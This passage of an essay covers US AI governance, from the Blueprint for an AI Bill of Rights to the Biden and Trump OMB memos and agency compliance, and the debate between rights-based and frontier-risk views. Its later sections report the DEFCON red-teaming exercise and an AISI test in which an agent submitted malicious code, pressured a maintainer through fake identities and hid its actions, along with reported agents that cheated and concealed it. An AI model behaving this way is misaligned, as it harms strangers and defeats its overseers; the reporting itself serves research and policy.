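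Several steps apply lessons from Friedler's research. Testing the software together with its reviewers avoids the framing trap, in which designers leave out the people who act on a score. Step 4 calls for a broad set of fairness measures and sets no numerical threshold, so an agency can't pass by satisfying one formula. But where the law does not require a fix, the agency can keep using a system with a large disparity if it documents a justification. The check for proxies can have the same gap as the 2015 repair if an agency tests attributes one at a time rather than in combination.

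### The critics and the authors' replies

The obvious criticism was that nobody had to follow the Blueprint. A disclaimer on its second page states that it is non-binding and "does not constitute U.S. government policy". Alex Engler, a Brookings fellow who generally praised the document, told Hendrix that calling it a bill of rights was probably a communications error. Venkatasubramanian replied that OSTP cannot make laws or regulations and had meant the Blueprint as a start. He added that waiting for a law might have produced nothing.

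Friedler said at Brookings that the principles were not new, but that the White House had now endorsed them and the companion gave policymakers and engineers guidance to work from. She compared the approach to product safety, which aims to prevent harm so that nobody has to litigate it later. Jerome Greco, a public defender on the panel, explained how litigation can fail. Police may use facial recognition to find a suspect, then show that person's photo to a witness. Prosecutors never introduce the software's match as evidence, so the defense gets no hearing on its reliability. Greco thought a statute could fix this but the Blueprint could not.

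Greco and Harlan Yu, who directs the technology and justice group Upturn, objected most strongly to the Blueprint's treatment of law enforcement and national security. The disclaimer states that the principles do not limit any lawful activity of police or intelligence agencies, and that notice may be inappropriate where it would expose police sources or methods. It also refers national security agencies to their own ethics principles. Yet the appendix lists predictive policing, facial recognition and criminal risk assessments as systems the Blueprint should cover. Yu was "extremely troubled" by the disclaimer, although he thought politics had probably made it necessary. Greco feared that an explicit exemption would embolden agencies that already expected to escape scrutiny. Friedler did not respond to this point during the panel. Venkatasubramanian had conceded most of the objection two months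 earlier, when he told Hendrix that policing had many known problems, very little governance and a lot of work still to do.

The third complaint was that agencies would follow up only where they wanted to. Engler liked leaving the details to agencies that know housing or healthcare, but he warned that "if the agency doesn't want to do it, you get nothing." He saw very little action on insurance or access to education and almost none on policing. Agencies had also done the bare minimum when President Trump's first administration ordered them to list their own uses of AI. Friedler answered that agencies were already acting, including those that enforce the law, and that companies could make trustworthy AI a competitive advantage. Neither answer addresses agencies that do not want to act, and to move them the White House needed requirements they had to follow.

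### From the Blueprint to a binding memo

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can issue such instruments because it sets internal rules for federal agencies. Congress had already directed it, in laws passed in 2020 and 2022, to write guidance on AI. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which is better known for its testing rules for large models. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) quote the order's instruction that OMB require minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. These practices were to draw, where appropriate, on the Blueprint and on a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, was also the lead author of the paper on the five traps.

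OMB issued the resulting memorandum, M-24-10 (the Biden AI memo), in March 2024. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to adopt the minimum practices for AI that affected rights or safety. After that, they had to stop using any such AI that didn't comply until it did. Each agency also had to publish an inventory of its AI uses and appoint a chief AI officer, who could grant waivers.

Friedler and Selbst compare passages from the two documents to show that the memo drew on the Blueprint. Both call for testing that follows "domain-specific best practices, when available", under conditions that "mirror as closely as possible" those of actual use. Their lists of affected rights, opportunities and services are also nearly the same. But the memo applies only where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision, which is narrower than the Blueprint's test. It also mostly leaves out data privacy,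 partly, according to Friedler and Selbst, because some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 already covered it. The memo's testing passage adds that an agency that can't see a vendor's code or data must test the system in other ways, for instance by sending it queries and observing the outputs. This resembles Friedler's 2016 work on auditing from the outside.

The Biden AI memo, like the Blueprint, names the effects agencies have to guard against. OMB could instead have relied more on NIST's framework, which does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. Friedler and Selbst point out that an organization with a high tolerance for risk could follow that framework while doing little or nothing.

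They call the OMB memos "intermediate instruments", meaning documents that turn broad principles into steps that many different offices can follow. The federal government uses AI to detect invasive bullfrogs and to estimate veterans' risk of suicide, so no single detailed rule could cover every use, and "be fair" is too vague to check. The memos therefore mostly prescribe procedures and leave the substance to agencies that know their fields. Canada instead has its agencies fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk score, and a higher score brings stricter requirements. Safeguards of one kind can offset risks of another in the total score, a trade-off that a list of mandatory practices does not allow.

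### The Trump memo

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 soon after returning to office in January 2025, and a further order gave OMB 60 days to revise the memo. OMB issued the replacement, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, on April 3, 2025 as memorandum M-25-21 (the Trump AI memo). Friedler and Selbst were surprised by how much of the old text it kept.

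| | Biden AI memo | Trump AI memo |
|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, with extra duties for the first | One category, "high-impact" AI |
| If a use fails the minimum practices | The agency must stop it | The agency must stop it |
| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, training, appeals, public feedback | Included | Included, often in less detail |
| Notice to people whom a decision harms | Included | Dropped |
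| Option to opt out | Included | Dropped |
| Discrimination | Reduce unlawful discrimination, harmful bias and losses of equity | Look for effects that may break civil rights law, and mitigate them appropriately |
| Length | About 14,700 words | About 9,700 words |

Some of the cuts may be plain editing, because merging the two categories made some passages redundant and OMB no longer had to introduce the whole idea to agencies. Friedler and Selbst concede that they often can't tell an edit from a change of policy. But the words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear, and the new list of uses presumed to be high-impact omits election systems and a wide range of educational software.

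The loss of notice matters more than its single row in the table suggests, because it can also weaken appeals. Under the Trump memo, a claimant flagged by a fraud detector can still appeal, but may never learn that software was involved and so may not know what to challenge. The Blueprint treats notice as a prerequisite for the other protections.

The change on discrimination depends on what the government counts as illegal. In Executive Order 14281, also from April 2025, Trump declared that the doctrine of disparate impact "violates our Constitution". Suppose the fraud detector unintentionally flags 8% of honest claims from one group and 4% from another. Under the Biden AI memo, agencies were supposed to reduce such a disparity whether or not it was illegal. Under the Trump AI memo, they are supposed to look for possible violations of civil rights law, and the administration does not accept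 that an unintended disparity is a violation. Friedler and Selbst call the order's position an incorrect statement of current law. An executive order can't repeal a statute, but an official who wants to ignore the disparity now has the president's support.

Friedler is judging her own work. She and Selbst disclose in the article that she helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the Biden AI memo, and they praise that memo's "lasting legacy" in their conclusion. Readers can check the matching passages and deletions themselves, but the explanation for the continuity is more open to doubt. Friedler and Selbst argue that any large government needs an intermediate instrument, so a new administration will tend to keep a workable one. They also mention simpler reasons: some officials served in more than one of the administrations, rewriting the memo from scratch would have been a lot of work,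 and the laws of 2020 and 2022 still required guidance.

Quinn Anex-Ries, an outside analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, reads the memos similarly. In FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, he says the Trump version changed some things but largely kept the risk management practices, which he takes as a sign of broad support for such safeguards. His comment does not address the narrower protection against discrimination. The two memos share most of their procedure, but the second gives agencies much less reason to look for the kind of harm Friedler has studied since 2014.

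### What agencies did with the rules

The first inventories under the Biden AI memo were due after the 2024 election, and Friedler and Selbst found the results mixed. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) listed 229 uses, including 145 that affected rights or safety, nearly all of which had extensions. The assessments it had finished were thorough. For its suicide-risk model, the VA reported that clinicians might rely too much on the score, that bias could lead to unfair allocation of care, and that the model's accuracy was declining while staff prepared an update.

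The Department of Justice listed 240 uses, 140 of them affecting rights or safety, and took no extensions. For every implemented use it had to assess, it gave the key risks as "None". These uses included biometric systems and ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system with well-known false-alert problems, some described in a report the department had funded. On paper, Justice was still on time, while the VA was late. Checking whether an agency has completed a procedure is a poor way to tell a good assessment from an empty one. Friedler and Selbst accept that uneven compliance is inherent in deferring to agencies, and that the memo may have left more of the oversight to later administrations than its writers intended.

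The Trump AI memo set a new deadline of April 3, 2026. According to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), 56 agencies reported 3,611 uses and classed 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact. The VA accounted for 215 of those. The Pentagon and intelligence agencies did not have to report, so the gap that the Blueprint's critics complained about remains. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also required agencies to provide information about any waivers.

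FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. The VA had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had withdrawn four others from deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed an unfinished monitoring plan and no completed independent review. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services were among the departments that had posted no update. Most agencies did not mention waivers. The Department of Energy was one of the few with a waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

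Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some uses. The Department of Energy removed it from two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which exempted them from the minimum practices, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These changes may well be correct, since an office assistant rarely decides anyone's rights, but the agency that has to carry out the safeguards also decides whether they apply. The Small Business Administration had found no high-impact uses, and in September its inspector general told it to classify them better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

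The same question has come up in hiring, the subject of Friedler's first fairness paper. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the category that needs stricter risk management. If agencies follow that advice, a program that helps rank job applicants could avoid the mandatory testing, even though the Blueprint includes hiring algorithms among its examples of systems to cover.

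Reports from 2026 suggest that compliance still lagged behind the rules. In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) conclude that Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. The Blueprint's last principle also depends on having enough staff to review what the software does. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that a technology official at the Department of Agriculture no longer considers that workable.

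## Rights-based governance and the frontier-risk view, 2023 to 2026

Executive Order 14110 contained two kinds of rules for AI. One kind, which led to the Biden AI memo, depended on what a system does to people. The other required companies to test their largest models and report the results to the government. Soon after President Biden signed the order, Friedler explained why she preferred the first kind, writing with Janet Haven and Brian Chen, the executive director and policy director of Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's effects on society.

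Friedler, Haven and Chen (2023), in *How the AI Executive Order and OMB memo introduce accountability*, noted with approval that the order and OMB's draft memo "focus on current harms and not existential risk", meaning the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Their list of public worries about generative AI included "the overblown notion that it will end humanity as we know it". They did not argue for this view, since their subject was the two documents.

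Their position is a form of rights-based governance, in which rules apply to a system when it affects people's rights, opportunities or access to services. On the frontier-risk view, policy should instead prioritize the severe or catastrophic dangers of the most capable models.

### Objections to the rules for large models

Friedler and her co-authors thought that requiring companies to test models in advance against set standards and report the results could be useful, but they objected to how Biden's executive order did this. To bind private companies without a new law, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defense. That limited the required tests to threats to national defense and critical infrastructure, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, so a company could pass them all with a chatbot that gave worse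 housing advice to Black users.

Friedler and colleagues also criticized how the order selected models. Its general threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. They wrote that the definitions seemed to come wholesale from a policy document by OpenAI and others, and that the size thresholds had little substantive justification. If one company trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and a rival used better methods to get the same abilities from 5 × 10²⁵, the order would cover only the first model. They warned that technical progress could leave some of the most harmful systems outside the rule.

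Their last objection was that the order relied only on red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. OMB's draft memo also required impact assessments and public consultation, and it applied the same protections to generative AI as to any other AI. They wanted private companies to use the full range of such methods. They also regretted some omissions, including a ban on police use of emotion-recognition software and a duty to report the energy and water the biggest systems consume.

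### What red-teaming can find

A month earlier, in the Data & Society policy brief *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler, Singh and colleagues had argued against relying on red-teaming. The brief's main example was a public exercise at DEFCON, a large security conference, in August 2023. More than 2,200 people took 50-minute turns attacking eight language models. They had 21 set challenges, which the organizers had sorted by the Blueprint's principles. One was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number, and more than 1,000 submissions succeeded. Judges accepted about half of all submissions, but this is weak evidence about ordinary use because the participants were trying to break the models.

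The credit card challenge suits red-teaming because it is easier to agree on whether the model revealed the number than on whether an answer is fair. Red-teaming can also miss unfairness that appears only in the totals. For example, a model that screens résumés may recommend men more often than equally qualified women, even if each recommendation looks reasonable by itself.

The DEFCON organizers set the challenges in advance, so the exercise could not find failures that nobody had thought to look for. Some participants said it was therefore not really red-teaming. Friedler and colleagues recommended using the method alongside impact assessments, outside audits and public consultation. They wanted outsiders to have full access to the system, and organizers to disclose their findings and acknowledge what the exercise cannot assess. The organization also needs staff and money ready to fix the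 problems. Friedler and colleagues rejected red-teaming as a seal of approval because passing shows only that a model passed the tests it was given. The brief draws on fieldwork and interviews and does not measure how much more an audit or an impact assessment would have caught at DEFCON.

### Her policy work since 2023

Besides analyzing the OMB memos, Friedler has addressed particular uses of AI in her later policy work. She testified at Philadelphia City Council's first AI hearing, explaining what AI is and that it is not magic. She also belongs to a surveillance transparency project, whose *About Us* page lists her with Danaé Metaxa and Emma Lurie of the University of Pennsylvania and Emma Fauser, a Haverford undergraduate.

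Friedler made her most drastic proposal with Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the Center for Technology Innovation at Brookings. Their *Schools Went After Cellphones. Now It's Time to Ban Generative AI* (2025) urged schools to stop students using generative AI for essays, homework, studying and coding until researchers know how it affects learning and there are enough safeguards. Only classes about AI would be exempt. Friedler had seen third-year students unable to begin an assignment because they had relied on AI tools in their introductory courses. In September 2026, Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* reported that New York City had since blocked AI for roughly 600,000 students through eighth grade and that Los Angeles had suspended its use on school devices for the school year.

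Neither Friedler nor the ACM policy committee she chairs is known to have made a public statement on existential risk since November 2023, so it is unclear whether the events of 2026 have changed her mind.

### The frontier-risk case

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on deep learning. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers at the leading companies, Bengio (2026) writes that the field is developing "increasingly capable systems that we still don't know how to control". The companies are also pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, so AI capabilities could grow much faster than safeguards.

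Joe Benton writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety" because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He expects that AI agents smarter than any living person may exist within a couple of years, with aims that differ from those of their overseers, and writes that "humanity may not survive this transition."

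If Bengio and Benton are right, much of rights-based governance would come too late, because appeals, monitoring and orders to stop using a system work only if people can still correct a mistake after they notice it.

Both cite events as well as forecasts. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given on September 23, 2026, describes agents that had broken out of containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. Benton mentions hundreds of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio does not expect governments to regulate in time, so the letter asks safety-minded staff to leave. It is partly a recruiting appeal for groups such as LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build safer AI, but Bengio is not the only source for the incidents.

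### An attack during a safety test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has described one such incident in detail. In July 2026 it was measuring how well AI agents could attack computer networks. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI deliberately left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, as it usually did then.

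AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and ended the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm.

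The test partly explains the misbehaviour. The task was hard, and errors in some prompts led the agent to believe it could succeed only by exceeding the task's scope. Nobody had told it not to deceive people. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the test in simulation to study the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, so simple confusion about what was real does not adequately excuse the behaviour.

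AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) treats the behavior as partly an alignment failure, meaning that the model did not reliably act as its operators intended. AISI saw few such events, under unusual conditions, and cautions that it cannot say how likely they are elsewhere. The case is good evidence that a model trying to finish a task can deceive and attack strangers without being asked to. It is much weaker evidence about human extinction, since one careful maintainer was enough to stop the worst attempt.

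### The Blueprint applied to the incident

The Blueprint had no legal force, even in the United States, but its principles can still be used to test the approach. It covers automated systems that could affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources. The agent was certainly automated, but it is less clear that it could affect any of these, because its assigned job was to break into a simulated network. A strict reader would exclude it, while a looser one might count the possible effects on the software's users.

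If the Blueprint did apply, the principle that systems should be safe and effective would have helped most. It calls for identifying foreseeable risks beforehand, monitoring the system and letting independent evaluators examine it. AISI had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran, and is now adding some. The privacy principle might have covered the agent's research into the maintainers. Notice would have helped the person the fake identities were pressuring, but AISI could not have given it because it did not know its agent was contacting anyone. The principle on discrimination had no bearing on the case. Nor did the right to reach a human, because nobody had made a decision for the maintainer to appeal.

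A rule triggered by a system's use depends on someone knowing what that use will be. Here the intended use was a test, and the danger came from what the agent did outside the test.

### Uses, capabilities and proof of harm

That is the best argument for attaching some rules to what a model can do. But a rule about advanced capabilities would not cover a simple formula that wrongly flags people for benefits fraud, which may do more damage to the people it affects than any chatbot. Each kind of rule misses the other's central case, so a government worried about both kinds of harm needs both kinds of rule. Friedler's criticism of Executive Order 14110 is compatible with this, because she and her co-authors objected to the scope of the tests and to size as a measure of danger. Regulators could instead judge danger by a model's abilities, such as skill at breaking into real software. Abilities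 are more directly related to the danger but harder to measure, and AISI's experience shows that measuring them can put outsiders at risk.

The two sides also seem to disagree about how much evidence should come before a rule, though Friedler is willing to act on incomplete evidence when the stakes seem high enough. In 2023 she and her co-authors praised OMB's draft for building on a decade of work documenting harm, whereas Bengio wants to act before the worst harm occurs. But Friedler and Turner Lee concede that some uses of generative AI might help students and still argue that "education is too important for us to wait".

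The two cases differ in how much the precaution sacrifices and in how directly anyone has seen the harm. A school can lift a ban the following year, and Friedler had already watched her own students struggle. Slowing the development of advanced AI everywhere would sacrifice far more, to prevent something that has never happened. Bengio's side can fairly answer that nobody can wait for a documented case of extinction. That makes precaution reasonable, but it doesn't settle how likely the catastrophe is or how much to give up to avoid it. The letter's standard, "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable", is little help in deciding how much to give up, since no policy reduces the risk to zero. Incidents like AISI's matter more to the argument because they test one of its premises, that capable models will act against their operators' intentions.

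### Whether one concern crowds out the other

In 2023, Friedler and her co-authors complained that the order's model tests ignored most public concerns about generative AI. That is a milder criticism than saying that talk of extinction crowds out everything else. Bengio, who has worked on both kinds of risk, told The Obsolete Newsletter that the choice between AI ethics and AI safety is false. According to the newsletter, however, many people who work on existential risk pay little attention to immediate harms.

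Executive Order 14110 supports Bengio's view to some extent, because it combined civil rights enforcement with tests for bioweapons and cyberattacks, and President Trump revoked both together. Competition for skilled staff is a more realistic worry. The order and the draft memo contained well over 100 pages of tasks, and Friedler and colleagues asked who would do them all.

The two camps partly overlap. In 2023 Friedler and more than 250 others signed a statement from FAccT that urged policymakers to use existing research on the harms of AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability". Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also signed it. The statement does not mention extinction, so researchers could sign it whatever their view of that risk.

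### Shared ground and a position in between

Both sides want tests before release and evaluators independent of the developer. The 2023 red-teaming brief called for outside access and disclosure. After several incidents in 2026, Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, access for an initial eight weeks, and AISI plans to have METR review AISI's own incident. AISI's test also supports the brief's point about fixed challenges, because it let agents act freely and exposed behavior that AISI had not anticipated, which the 21 set tasks at DEFCON could not have done.

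Neither side trusts companies to police themselves. Friedler, Haven and Chen preferred binding rules to voluntary commitments and wanted Congress to write protections into law. Bengio calls for institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The two sides agree on independent evaluation, but that doesn't settle what evaluators should spend their time on, because looking for discrimination in hiring takes different data and skills from looking for a model that deceives its operators.

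Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a position between the two. They group people by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They place themselves among those who do both. They say many AI chief executives take only AI's power seriously, because those executives expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a separate species.

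Kapoor and colleagues expect human and organizational change to determine how fast AI changes society, and they want researchers to gather evidence on whether recursive self-improvement is coming. They treat alignment as one defense among many and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand failures and attacks, the most neglected. They share Friedler's concern for institutions and Bengio's view that advanced AI could change society profoundly, but they doubt the change will be as sudden as Bengio expects.

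The UK incident supports their argument but also gives reason for caution. Ordinary code review stopped the worst attack, and a member of the public, suspicious of a malicious file, opened it only in an isolated environment. But AISI judged that several cases were close calls that depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.
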